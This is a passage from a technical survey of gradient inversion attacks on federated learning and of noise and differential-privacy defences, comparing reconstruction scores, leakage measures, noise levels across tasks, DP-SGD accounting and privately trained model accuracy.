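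The attack's failures support this too. In a test with a different defence, one private photograph showed a Bernese mountain dog with a person. The reconstruction included the dog but left out the person, whose privacy was presumably at stake. Li and colleagues explain that the generator rarely produces people in pictures of that class. In another case, the reconstructed object faced a different direction.

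The face results from Li and colleagues are harder to dismiss. At σ = 0.1 the attack did not reproduce the exact face, but they judged that it recovered gender, hair style and colour, skin colour, head position and background colour. Gender is weak evidence because the network's task was to classify it, so the attacker could read it from the gradient as the label. But neither the label nor a generator of average faces would give the right background or head position, so that information must have come from the gradient.

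Giving the attacker the wrong prior is a good way to test whether the gradient or the prior supplies the content of a reconstruction. Meng and colleagues used a diffusion model trained only on faces to attack images of faces, scenes and ImageNet objects. On the convolutional network, it scored 41 dB on faces, 26 dB on scenes and 27 dB on objects. This model could not have produced the right scene by itself, so the gradient supplied the content. But these tests had no noise, and at σ = 0.1 a model trained on the wrong subject would presumably do much worse.

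Noisy reconstructions need a baseline that shows what the prior achieves alone. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used their starting image, an average X-ray, as that baseline. Yue and colleagues compared reconstructions with other photographs of the same ImageNet class, which scored 7.7 dB on average. A stricter control would be to run the whole attack on the noisy gradient of a different image with the same label. Only an improvement over that score would be evidence that the attacker had learned something about the target photograph.

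The objection shows that a high-quality picture proves little, but such a picture can still contain private information. If a hospital's noisy gradient lets an attacker generate a realistic X-ray with the patient's actual condition, the condition has leaked even though the bones in the image are invented.

### What should a leakage measure count?

Yue and colleagues tried to measure leakage of content instead of pixels. For each reconstruction, they searched an ImageNet generator for a realistic picture resembling it. An image classifier then tagged the original image and the generated picture with labels such as "snow", "mailbox" or "beak". The score is the number of tags the two pictures share divided by the number of different tags across both, so identical lists score 1.

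| Photograph | Direct copy, PSNR (dB) | Direct copy, tag overlap | Generated copy, PSNR (dB) | Generated copy, tag overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 22.1 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 0.63 |
| Mailbox | 21.3 | 0.43 | 14.5 | 0.60 |
| Robin | 20.8 | 0.25 | 15.3 | 0.60 |
| Butterfly | 21.3 | 0.31 | 13.9 | 0.58 |

On all four photographs, the direct copies leak far more by PSNR, but the generated copies leak more by tag score. The tag score can detect a resemblance that pixel measures miss, since the generated robin had the right size, colouring and posture but an SSIM of only 0.29. It can also miss a leak. The direct copy of the robin had a tag score of 0.25, the same as an unrelated photograph from the same class, although at 20.8 dB it was plainly a copy of the private picture. The classifier probably struggles with the blur and artefacts of a direct copy, which a person would ignore.

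Yue and colleagues present the tags as a supplement to the existing scores. They note that the tags leave out actions, orientation and body size, and that the classifier makes mistakes, such as finding a shoe in the generated picture of the dog. Their method also failed on crowded scenes and did not reveal who the person was in pictures of faces.

For photographs of people, a useful measure may be how often an attack reveals who is pictured. Ren and colleagues tested this by passing reconstructed faces to networks trained to recognise 100 people. When the faces were reconstructed from undefended gradients of single images, one network identified the right person 30.7% of the time and ranked that person in its top five 88.4% of the time. Random guessing would give 1% and 5%. The test included only successful reconstructions, so the rates for all attacked images would be lower.

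The answer depended on the recogniser. A second network named the right person only 11.5% of the time and did better on copies from the 2019 attack, at 15.6%. The networks completely failed to recognise some copies that looked almost identical to the original. A low recognition score is therefore a poor guarantee of safety, since a relative or colleague might identify a face that the software cannot.

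Labels leak even more easily than images. Ren and colleagues found that their attack, GRNN, could still infer the label when the noise had ruined the image. In Liu and colleagues' tests at ε = 1, GRNN recovered every label on all three datasets, while its reconstructed images scored between 12 and 18 dB. In a medical classifier the label may be the diagnosis, and looking at reconstructed scans to choose a noise level would not show whether the label is protected.

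Yue and colleagues also object to counting attacks as successes or failures. In their tests, the copies got worse gradually as the noise increased, and there was no point at which the private content disappeared. Choosing a threshold therefore requires deciding what to protect. At σ = 0.1, Li and colleagues' attack revealed the hair and skin colour of the person in the photograph but not their identity. That noise level would be acceptable to a client who wants to hide identities, but not to one who wants to hide ethnicity.

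## Why does a noise level that works on one task fail on another?

Even after an operator has chosen an attack to defend against and decided what counts as a leak, the right σ still depends on the task. The protective level is the smallest σ that stops the attack, and the tolerable level is the largest σ whose accuracy loss the operator will accept. Plain noise works on a task only if the protective level is below the tolerable one. Both levels depend on the data, the model and the way clients train.

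| Change | Protective σ | Tolerable σ |
|---|---|---|
| Larger images | usually falls | little direct change |
| Harder task | little direct change | falls |
| More parameters | rises | usually falls |
| Larger batches | falls | little change |
| More local steps per upload | can rise or fall | rises |
| Later stage of training | falls | falls |

### Dataset and input size

In *Random Gradient Masking as a Defensive Measure to Deep Leakage*, Kim and Park (2024) used the same attack (iDLG) and architecture (ResNet-18) on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and LFW faces shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The attack tended to darken the images it reconstructed, so they tried 20 brightness corrections on each one and kept the highest SSIM.

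| σ | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | LFW faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.27 |

If an SSIM of 0.5 counts as safe, the digits reach it at σ = 0.25, the faces at about 0.35 by interpolation, and the CIFAR-10 photographs only at 0.5. The digits look easiest to protect partly because their undefended score was already low. The attack darkened the strokes but not the black background, and brightening the whole image couldn't correct that. Relative to the undefended scores, σ = 0.5 reduced SSIM by about half for digits and CIFAR-10 and by almost three quarters for faces, so the ranking of the datasets depends on whether protection is measured by the final SSIM or by the reduction from the undefended score.

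Kim and Park found no σ at which leakage suddenly stopped. They tested no σ above 0.5 because 0.25 already slowed training on CIFAR-10 considerably. That training test used a smaller network, a ResNet-20, with ten clients and 25 rounds. It covered only CIFAR-10, so the tolerable noise level for digits or faces is unknown.

The harm to training may not apply to noisy gradients either, because in Kim and Park's pseudocode clients add the noise to the trained weights they upload. They trained with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001, which typically moves a weight by about 0.001 per step, so noise of 0.25 is as large as hundreds of steps. One step of ordinary gradient descent changes the weights by exactly the learning rate times the gradient, so at a learning rate of 0.01, noise of σ = 0.01 on the weight change has the same effect as σ = 1 on the gradient. A noise level copied from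 a study that adds noise to gradients can therefore be a hundred times too large for a system that sends weight changes.

Ren and Zhang also held σ fixed across datasets, and the effect of the noise differed most on their third dataset, ImageNet. At σ = 0.001, the strongest attack, CI-Net, scored an SSIM of 0.94 on CIFAR-10 (0.99 without noise) and 0.80 on chest X-rays (0.95 without). On ImageNet, the same noise cut its score from 0.65 to 0.14. An operator who tested only on ImageNet would consider σ = 0.001 fairly safe, but an attacker could then reconstruct nearly perfect copies of small photographs from clients' gradients.

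Image size probably accounts for much of the difference between tasks. If the attacker has no prior, the lower bound on their error is mσ²/‖G‖² per pixel, where m is the number of pixel values and ‖G‖² measures how strongly the gradient responds to them. A 224 × 224 photograph has 49 times as many values as a 32 × 32 one, so if the total response stayed the same, σ could be one-seventh as large for the same bound. In practice the response also grows with the image, and in a fully connected first layer it grows in proportion, which cancels the advantage. However, large photographs are harder to recover even from clean gradients, so they need less added noise.

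The dataset can't explain every difference. Ren and Zhang also ran iDLG on CIFAR-10 against a ResNet-18, and σ = 0.004 cut the SSIM from 0.40 to 0.14. Kim and Park used the same attack and dataset, and a network also called ResNet-18, but needed σ = 0.5, over a hundred times as much, to halve the SSIM. The cause must therefore be in the details of the network or the training.

### Model size and architecture

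Noise works far better on small models of tabular data. *TabLeak* (Vero, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) presents an attack designed to recover rows of a table, such as one person's age, sex and occupation. The attack searches with probabilities in place of fixed categories, repeats the search from 30 random starts and takes the median answer for each feature. Its score is the share of features it recovers, with categories matched exactly and numbers matched within a tolerance.

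Noise was tested on Adult, a set of about 45,000 US census records with 14 features each, using a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each and batches of 32 records.

| σ | Features recovered | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| 0.001 | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| 0.01 | 58.0% | 84.4% |
| 0.1 | 41.3% | 84.1% |

Guessing each feature from its overall frequency in the data is 58.0% accurate. At σ = 0.01, the attack therefore did no better than guessing, and the classifier's accuracy fell by 0.2 points. Even σ = 0.1 lowered it by only 0.5 points. However, an average no better than guessing may still hide individual leaks. Without noise, on batches of 128, the attack averaged 71% against 61% for guessing, but it was over 90% correct on the quarter of features where its 30 searches agreed most. An attacker can check that agreement without seeing the data.

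The network's small size, about 21,000 parameters, only partly explains why the noise lowers its accuracy so little. At σ = 0.1 the noise on one gradient has a length of about 14. In Zhou and Zhu's CIFAR-10 test, averaged noise of about that length lowered accuracy by 19 points. The census task is much easier. Vero and colleagues found that a plain linear model scores 84.7% on it, only 0.3 points below the best of their networks, so a rough gradient is probably enough to find a good solution.

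Adding parameters makes both levels worse. A network with three layers of 400 neurons has 17 times as many parameters as the smaller network, so the same σ would add a noise vector about four times as long. Each neuron can also give the attacker another noisy copy to average. Without noise, the attack recovered 90% of the features from the larger network on Adult. On a set of German credit records, it recovered 99.8% from the larger network and 84% from the smaller one. The extra size brought almost no gain in accuracy on Adult.

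Large language models have both problems. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, attacked BERT while it learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical on the CoLA dataset. Their attack, Grab, alternates between searching for the words and for their order. It also estimates which neurons the client switched off at random during training, a common technique called dropout. Without noise, Grab recovered about 88% of the words from single sentences.

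They measured the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

| Noise level | 0 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

At 0.05 the model was close to useless, and Feng and colleagues report that Grab still recovered a substantial part of the text at almost every level. No σ in their range protected the text while keeping the loss in performance tolerable. Noise of 0.01 lowered the language model's score by a third but barely affected the census classifier trained on Adult. The noise levels aren't strictly comparable, because Feng and colleagues' clients clipped gradients before adding noise, but the difference is large.

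Feng and colleagues attribute this to the small gradients of pretrained models. A model that already handles language well needs only slight changes for a new task, so even light noise overwhelms the gradients. They suggest that the newly added classification layer could tolerate more noise because its gradients are larger. If so, the tolerable noise level differs between layers of one network, and a single σ is too high for some and too low for others. Wang and colleagues address this with Outpost, which sets the noise for each layer from the spread of its weights.

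A model's architecture affects leakage independently of its size. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* concerns vision transformers that clients fine-tune with LoRA, a method that trains a few small added matrices and freezes the rest, so the attacker sees far fewer gradient entries. On single CIFAR-10 images, an attack with an image generator scored 15.8 dB on the standard design and 25.9 dB when the server added trainable parameters that record each patch's position. Noise of σ = 0.01 removed most of that gain and reduced SSIM from 0.79 to 0.31. A client who measured leakage on the standard design would have badly underestimated the risk from the modified one.

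The noise level a client needs can also depend on the mode in which it runs its network. Wang and colleagues found that attacks on ResNets relied heavily on code that put the client's model into evaluation mode, where batch normalisation uses stored averages. Real clients train in training mode, so a σ chosen with the published attack code may be higher than they need.

### Batch size and local steps

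Vero and colleagues repeated the noise test on four tabular datasets and found that smaller batches need more noise. In the division attack, the protective σ is inversely proportional to the batch size. A client with 100 records and batches of 32 ends every pass with a batch of 4, which by this rule needs eight times as much noise as the full batches. Batch size has much less effect on how much noise training can tolerate. Averaging over a larger batch shrinks the gradient somewhat because the examples' gradients partly cancel, but the part they share, which the model learns from, stays the same size.

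More local steps raise the tolerable noise level if the client adds noise only once per upload, but their effect on the attacker varies. For a client with 32 Adult records, making ten passes over the data instead of one lowered TabLeak's score from 80.7% to 72.8%. Geiping's cosine attack dropped from 65.2% to 53.1%, which is worse than guessing. On handwritten characters, Dimitrov and colleagues found the reverse: ten passes leaked more images than a single pass. An operator can't assume that a σ tested with one local schedule is safe for another, even if the new schedule has more steps.

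### Starting weights and the stage of training

Two untrained copies of the same architecture can leak very differently. In *Cracking Federated Privacy* (USENIX Security 2026), Zhu, Yang and colleagues started a ResNet-18 with several standard random initialisation schemes and ran the cosine attack on 20 images per dataset, without noise.

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10: zero entries | CIFAR-10: PSNR | Faces: zero entries | Faces: PSNR |
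|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24% | 37.9 dB | 20% | 18.9 dB |
| Orthogonal | 27% | 28.2 dB | 21% | 17.0 dB |
| Normal | 28% | 22.7 dB | 24% | 13.3 dB |
| Pretrained on ImageNet | not tested | not tested | 34% | 11.2 dB |

The attack tended to do worse when more of the gradient's entries were exactly zero. The correlation was moderate (−0.48 on CIFAR-10 and −0.68 on faces), and testing four schemes for setting the starting weights can't prove that the zeros are the cause. Still, the choice of starting weights changed the attacker's score by 15 dB on CIFAR-10, about as much as raising σ from 0.01 to 0.1 did in Meng's test on faces.

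Zhu, Yang and colleagues show that it is risky for a client to assume normal starting weights need less noise. With these weights, their attack reached 47.7 dB on CIFAR-10, while the best older attack reached 25.5 dB, so the weakness lay in the older attacks. Their attack first matches the gradient's direction, with extra emphasis on the non-zero entries, and then refines the magnitude. Gaussian noise would weaken part of this method because it makes every entry non-zero and so hides which ones were zero.

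Gradients shrink during training. Published tests of noise seldom list gradient lengths, but the effect can be calculated at the output layer, where backpropagation starts. An untrained ten-class network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so its output errors are −0.9 for the true class and 0.1 for each of the others, which form a vector of length about 0.95. A trained network that gives the true class a probability of 0.95 has an error vector of length about 0.05. Backpropagation multiplies this vector through all earlier layers, so if nothing else changed, the whole gradient would be about 18 times shorter, and an 18th of the noise would protect the image equally well.

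For hard examples, the error vector doesn't shrink during training. If the trained network gives 0.95 to a wrong class and 0.05 to the right one, the error vector has a length of 1.34, longer than before training. Lowering σ as the average gradient shrinks would expose these examples, which are often unusual. Keeping σ at its starting value protects them, but the noise then swamps the average gradient.

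How quickly leakage falls during training also depends on the data. Vero and colleagues attacked their network after 1 and 15 passes of training. On Adult, the share of features recovered fell from 79% to 65%, while on the German credit records it fell only from 94% to 90%. Since the server chooses when to attack, a fixed σ has to be high enough for the round that leaks most.

### What a search for σ costs

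No formula predicts either level for a new task, so an operator has to find them by trial:

1. Choose a grid of candidate values for σ.
2. For each value, train the model to the end with several learning rates and random seeds, and record the accuracy.
3. For each value, attack gradients from several stages of training with several attacks, images and random starts.
4. Take the smallest σ at which every attack fails, and check whether its accuracy cost is acceptable.

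Useful values in the evidence above range from 0.001 to 0.5. Six values from 0.001 to 0.3, each about three times the last, cover most of that range, although they are spaced as coarsely as those in the 2019 test. With four learning rates and three seeds, step 2 takes 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 training runs, plus the undefended runs.

Step 3 takes more computing time. Zhu, Yang and colleagues used 20 images and five random starts per setting, which is a modest sample. With five attacks at three stages of training, the grid takes 6 × 3 × 5 × 20 × 5 = 9,000 attack runs. At the 15 minutes that Huang and colleagues report for a CIFAR-10 batch, that is 2,250 hours, or about three months on one graphics card. Vero's tabular attack needs 50 batches × 30 starts = 1,500 searches for each noise level, but each search is quick because the network is so small.

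Each search for a noise level covers one dataset, one network and one training schedule, so changing any of them calls for a new search. Testing the middle of the range and halving it each time would save runs, but that relies on leakage falling steadily as σ rises, which doesn't always happen. In Ren and Zhang's CIFAR-10 test, the 2019 attack scored slightly higher at σ = 0.004 than at 0.001.

The search also needs private data. Scoring a reconstruction requires the original images, and the server that normally runs the training is the suspected attacker, so it should not have them. Public images could be used instead, but the σ found on them may not transfer. If clients run the trials on their real data, the server receives their gradients at every noise level on the grid. Each independent noisy copy of a gradient adds information in proportion to 1/σ². In the first round, where the starting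 weights can be the same in every trial, the six copies together reveal as much as a single copy with σ = 0.00094. A client that then chooses σ = 0.1 has already revealed more than it would have at 0.001.

An operator who starts at the highest noise level and works down limits the damage but can't avoid it, because confirming that a σ is the smallest safe one requires trying a lower one and seeing the attack succeed.

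### Scaling the noise to the gradient

Much of the variation comes from the length of the gradient, so an obvious remedy is to set the noise as a multiple of that length. If the noise vector is to be c times as long as the gradient g, and the gradient has d entries, then

σ = c‖g‖ / √d

The cosine between the noisy and the true gradient is then about 1/√(1 + c²) for any dataset, model or stage of training.

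Ren and Zhang tested almost exactly this rule in their NODE defence. The client removes the part of the noise that lies along the gradient, then scales the rest so that the cosine equals a chosen value. With 11 million parameters, random noise is already almost perpendicular to the gradient, so removing that part changes very little, and the results mainly reflect the scaling. For a cosine of 0.2, the noise is 4.9 times as long as the gradient.

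| | CIFAR-10 | Chest X-rays | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average SSIM, no defence | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Average SSIM, fixed σ = 0.004 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Average SSIM, cosine 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy cost, fixed σ = 0.004 | 6.2 | 6.2 | not measured |
| Accuracy cost, cosine 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | not measured |

One setting of the relative rule protected better than the fixed σ on all three datasets, and it reduced accuracy much less on the two where Ren and Zhang measured accuracy. Under the relative rule, the noise penalty shrinks with the gradient, so the client needs smaller steps but avoids the floor that a fixed σ sets. Some floor remains in practice because gradients from small batches don't vanish even when their average does.

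But all three tests used a ResNet-18, and model size is where the rule should fail. Take a fully connected layer of N neurons that all respond equally to one image, and an attacker who knows their output errors. The noise rule gives σ = c·δ·x̄, where x̄ is the root-mean-square pixel value. Averaging N copies then leaves an error of

c·x̄ / √N

per pixel. With c = 4.9 and x̄ = 0.5, the attacker gets 12 dB from 100 neurons and 32 dB from 10,000. The cosine is 0.2 in both cases. To hold the error constant, c would have to grow with √N, and every increase in c slows the training. The rule also ignores anything that changes leakage without changing the gradient's length. According to Zhu, Yang and colleagues, starting weights often do just that.

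The relative rule also lets the server work out the gradient's length. In NODE, the noise is perpendicular to the gradient and its length is a fixed multiple of the gradient's, so the server can calculate the gradient's length exactly by multiplying the upload's length by the cosine of the angle between the upload and the gradient. With ordinary Gaussian noise scaled the same way, the estimate is nearly as good. The server can measure the noise variance across 11 million entries to about 0.04%, and a record that lengthens the gradient by 1% raises that variance by 2%, a much larger change.

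That length shows how badly the model fits the client's data. If a hospital sends the gradient of one scan, a length near zero suggests a typical case that the model already handles, and a long gradient suggests an unusual one. If the server knows what a client's gradient would look like without a certain person's record, it can tell from the length alone whether the record was there.

Ren and Zhang prove that NODE gives the same formal privacy as DP-SGD if no example's gradient is more than b times as long as the average gradient. That condition can fail near the end of training, because the examples' gradients stay long individually but cancel out in the average. More basically, two datasets whose gradients differ in length produce NODE uploads of different lengths, so a server could always tell which of the two the client had, which rules out any guarantee of differential privacy.

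A client could instead scale its noise to the previous round's averaged update. The server already has that update, so the noise level would reveal nothing new. But a single unusual example could still produce a gradient far larger than the noise was meant to hide, unless the client clips the gradient before adding noise.

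## Can differential privacy choose the noise level?

Clipping a client's gradient sets a known limit on how much one person's data can change the upload. Differential privacy uses that limit to calculate a noise level, without attack runs or private test images. The operator still has to decide how strict the guarantee should be. Hiding whether a person took part takes far more noise than preventing a reconstruction of their photograph.

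### From a privacy budget to σ

A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Differential privacy guarantees that one record can't make any outcome more than e^ε times as likely, apart from a small probability δ. The factor is 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 3,000 at ε = 8. Practitioners call ε the privacy budget and set δ well below one over the number of records. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) list two useful consequences in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*. Nothing an attacker computes from a private output can weaken the guarantee, however good the attacker's image generator is. The budgets of successive releases also add up, so an operator can track the total.

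The Gaussian mechanism is the standard way to meet the definition. If one record can change the released vector by a length of at most C, noise with standard deviation

σ = C√(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

on every entry gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For C = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and ε = 1, the logarithm is 11.7 and σ comes to about 4.8 for a single release. If neighbouring datasets swap one record for another, instead of adding or removing one, the largest change is 2C and σ doubles.

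The proof of this formula covers only ε between 0 and 1. Near 1, the formula gives somewhat more noise than needed, since an exact calculation shows that σ = 3.7 would be enough. For large privacy budgets, it gives too little. At ε = 50 it gives σ = 0.097, for which the true δ is about 0.59 instead of 10⁻⁵.

Without clipping, gradient length has no bound C to put into the formula, so the plain defence has no differential privacy guarantee at any σ. If two datasets have gradients a distance of 1 apart, that distance is ten standard deviations at σ = 0.1, and the server can tell from one upload which dataset the client holds. Measuring the longest gradient in a trial run doesn't give a valid C, because the next client may have a longer one.

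### How DP-SGD spends the budget

DP-SGD, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016, applies the Gaussian mechanism at every training step:

1. Draw a random batch, including each of the n training examples with probability q.
2. Compute a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch.
3. Shrink any gradient longer than C to length C, by multiplying gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation zC, where z is the noise multiplier.
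5. Divide by the batch size B and update the weights.
6. Add the step's privacy cost to a running total, and stop when the budget runs out.

Each entry of the averaged gradient therefore carries noise of σ = zC/B.

Drawing batches at random reduces the privacy loss of each step, because any given record usually isn't in the batch. Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, give the formula: a step with privacy loss ε on its batch has a loss of only ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) on the whole dataset, where q is the sampling rate. With q = 0.01, a step at ε = 1 has a loss of 0.017. Adding up 1,000 such steps gives a total of 17, while a sharper composition theorem gives about 3, with a total δ near 10⁻⁴ either way. Modern accounting programs give even tighter bounds. Mokhtari and colleagues warn that a better accounting program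 can make the same training run look more private, so papers should name the one they used.

The result can be a very small σ. Shanmugam, Barnes and Taylor (2026), in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale*, measured the noise in a convolutional network trained at ε = 4. The σ column below assumes C = 1, which is consistent with the noise lengths they measured.

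| Batch size | Multiplier z | σ per entry | Length of noise | Gradient-to-noise ratio, CIFAR-10 | Same ratio, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.88 | 0.0034 | 5.71 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,024 | 1.38 | 0.0013 | 2.23 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 4,096 | 2.49 | 0.0006 | 1.01 | 1.75 | 0.20 |

The last CIFAR-10 ratio implies a gradient of length 1.76, but the average of gradients clipped to length 1 can't be longer than 1. The ratios may therefore describe gradients before clipping, and make the large batches look better than they are.

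### Noise from each client or after aggregation

In federated learning, the guarantee depends on who adds the noise. Under client-side noise, also called local differential privacy, each client clips its update to length C and adds noise with standard deviation zC before sending it. Averaging over K clients leaves noise of zC/√K in the model. Under central noise, a trusted party sums the clipped updates, adds noise of zC once and divides by K, which leaves zC/K. For the same z, the model receives √K times less noise, but the guarantee limits only what the averaged model reveals about a client and doesn't cover the clean updates that the trusted party sees.

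The table shows this for a ResNet-18 with 11 million parameters, C = 1 and z = 4.8 (ε = 1 for one round). The averaged update itself has a length of at most 1.

| Clients | Length of noise, client-side | Length of noise, central |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 160 |
| 10,000 | 160 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 16 | 0.016 |

It would take about 260 million clients for client-side noise to shrink to the length of the update, and about 16,000 for central noise. But central noise gives no protection against the server, which adds it and is the suspected attacker in gradient leakage. Secure aggregation uses cryptography to let the server decrypt only the sum of the uploads, so each client can add a small share of the noise, zC/√K, and the sum carries the full amount. Hatamizadeh and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add numbers it can't read, for the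 same purpose.

Clients can also run DP-SGD on their own examples. That protects each example in the upload, though a client with few examples has to add a lot of noise.

### What clipping settles and what it leaves open

Differential privacy helps most with choosing the noise level, which is the plain defence's main weakness. An operator can compute the noise multiplier z before training from ε, δ, the sampling rate and the number of steps. The calculation doesn't depend on the architecture or the content of the images, and Shanmugam and colleagues used the same multipliers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The operator therefore avoids the months of attack runs that a search for σ can require, as well as the leakage from trial uploads.

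The loss of accuracy doesn't carry over between tasks in the same way. At batch size 4,096, the same noise gave a gradient-to-noise ratio almost nine times lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, because the harder task produced a weaker average gradient. The operator still has to train a model to find out whether a given ε leaves it accurate enough.

Clipping also adds an error that averaging can't remove. If three examples have gradients of 4, −1 and −1 for one weight, their average is 0.67. Clipping with C = 1 changes the 4 to 1 and the average to −0.33, so the weight moves the wrong way. *DP-MicroAdam* (Hudişteanu, Kalinin and Cyffers, 2025) describes this bias, and its proof that the optimiser converges assumes that clipping affects a negligible share of gradients.

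Raising C reduces the bias but increases the noise in proportion. Once C is below the length of every gradient, lowering it further only shortens the steps, which a higher learning rate can undo. The best value depends on the task. Mokhtari and colleagues searched from 0.001 to 10, and for the models with the largest gradients the best C was 10, the largest value they tried. Hudişteanu and colleagues kept C at 1 and still matched or beat DP-SGD at most privacy budgets, so a suitable optimiser may make the choice of C matter less. Any search on private data uses up some of the privacy budget.

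DP-SGD may also require changes to the network. Batch normalisation mixes the examples in a batch, which breaks any bound on a single image's influence, so DP-SGD users replace it with normalisation within each image.

### A medical test

Hatamizadeh and colleagues observed both kinds of noise in one federated system. They simulated nine hospitals that classified chest X-rays as normal or COVID-positive, and repeated the test on photographs of the retina. Eight hospitals held between 8 and 512 training images and used batches of 4 or 8, while the ninth held one image. In each of 100 rounds, every hospital trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 for one pass over its data.

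Their main method was the percentile-scaled noise that left the single-image client exposed until the factor σ₀ reached about 25. The other hospitals' images were hard to identify at much lower noise. They call this method a simple Gaussian mechanism, but it has no finite ε, because nothing limits the size of the update and the noise level depends on the private data.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues then had the clients run DP-SGD with several clipping bounds and noise multipliers. DP-SGD stopped the leak from the single-image hospital, but lowered the shared model's accuracy more than the simple noise did. In both tests, accuracy fell as the noise rose. They plot these accuracies without tabulating them, so the drop in percentage points is hard to compare with other studies. They describe differential privacy as difficult to tune while keeping accuracy acceptable, and suggest that each client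 might need its own settings.

The comparison puts DP-SGD at a disadvantage, because DP-SGD does best with large datasets and batches and all nine hospitals together had 1,360 training images, though small hospitals do face this limitation in practice.

### Accuracy under DP-SGD in 2025 and 2026

Most published accuracies come from central training, in which a trusted party sees every example. These accuracies are close to the best a federated system could achieve with secure aggregation, and well above what it could achieve with client-side noise.

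Researchers at DeepMind set the reference point for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10 in 2022, and Rao and colleagues still compare their own method with that work in 2026. Using large batches, wide networks and several altered copies of each image, the DeepMind researchers reached 81.4% accuracy from scratch at ε = 8, while ordinary training exceeds 95%. On ImageNet, Google DeepMind (2022) reports 86.7% at ε = 8 for a model pretrained on a different dataset, close to the best results without privacy. The table also includes Mokhtari and colleagues' results for two medical datasets, CheXpert (chest X-rays) and EyePACS (retinal photographs). The medical scores are AUC, for which guessing gives 50 and perfect ranking gives 100.

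| Task | Public pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Same network without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | none | 56.8 | 81.4 | not listed |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | ImageNet | 94.7 | 96.7 | not listed |
| ImageNet, accuracy | none | not listed | 32.4 | not listed |
| ImageNet, accuracy | about 4 billion photographs | 84.4 | 86.7 | not listed |
| CheXpert, AUC | none | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
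| CheXpert, AUC | ImageNet | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| EyePACS, AUC | none | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| EyePACS, AUC | ImageNet | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |

The accuracy of models trained privately on ImageNet from scratch has improved slowly. Hudişteanu and colleagues reached 38.1% at ε = 8 and cite 39.2% as the best result, from 2023. Fine-tuning a pretrained model loses much less accuracy. Their largest pretrained vision transformer scored 97.1% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, compared with 98.5% without privacy, and 83.6% on CIFAR-100, compared with 90.5%.

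Pretraining helps most when the public images resemble the private ones, which is why Mokhtari and colleagues doubt that progress on CIFAR-10 carries over to medicine. Several techniques that raised CIFAR-10 accuracy did not help on retinal images. In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026), networks started from random weights scored between 50 and 57, little better than guessing, on five chest X-ray datasets at ε up to 9. Pretraining on ImageNet raised the scores to between 61 and 79, still 9 to 15 points below the same pretrained networks trained without privacy.

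A privacy budget doesn't determine accuracy, even on one dataset. Training from scratch on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, the DeepMind researchers reached 73.5% accuracy, Hudişteanu and colleagues' version of DP-SGD reached 62.0%, and Shanmugam and colleagues' best configuration reached 50.3%. Rao and colleagues report 88.2% at the same ε, but their method protects only the images and treats the labels as public.

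### When ε is too large to guide the choice

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImprovDML* that worst-case budgets make it impractical to choose σ. They study training without a server, in which agents exchange weights directly. In their simulation, 14 robots, one of them a saboteur, learned to sort points in a plane into two classes with a 17-weight network. Each honest robot added noise of σ = 2.0 to its gradient at each of 8,000 steps. The 2019 gradient-matching attack failed to recover a data point at that noise level, yet the differential privacy formula gave ε = 865.

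They blame the definition, which has to cover the two most different records possible, even though most pairs of records produce similar gradients. Their alternative, concentrated geo-privacy, lets the limit grow with the squared distance between two inputs. It requires no clipping and gives a parameter of 1.45 at the same σ.

The two numbers measure different things. The limit of 1.45 applies to inputs one unit apart. The robots' points lay in a square with sides of 16, so the squared distance between opposite corners is 512, and the limit for those corners is 1.45 × 512, or about 740.

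The ε of 865 also looks inflated. The formula assumes that one record can change the gradient by 18.4, twice the longest gradient Liu and colleagues observed. But each robot averaged over 16 examples, so if each example's gradient were clipped at that longest length, one record could change the average by at most 1.15. Putting 1.15 into the same formula gives an ε of about 14. The theorem behind the formula also requires σ to be larger than the change it hides, and σ = 2.0 is larger than 1.15 but not 18.4. The example shows how much loose accounting can distort ε, but not that σ = 2.0 is safe in general, because the attack was a single test on inputs of two numbers.

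### Blocking reconstruction takes less noise

Liu and colleagues have better grounds for suspecting that a large ε can coexist with useful protection. Differential privacy limits membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. A small leak can be enough to answer that yes-or-no question, whereas reconstructing a photograph requires recovering thousands of numbers.

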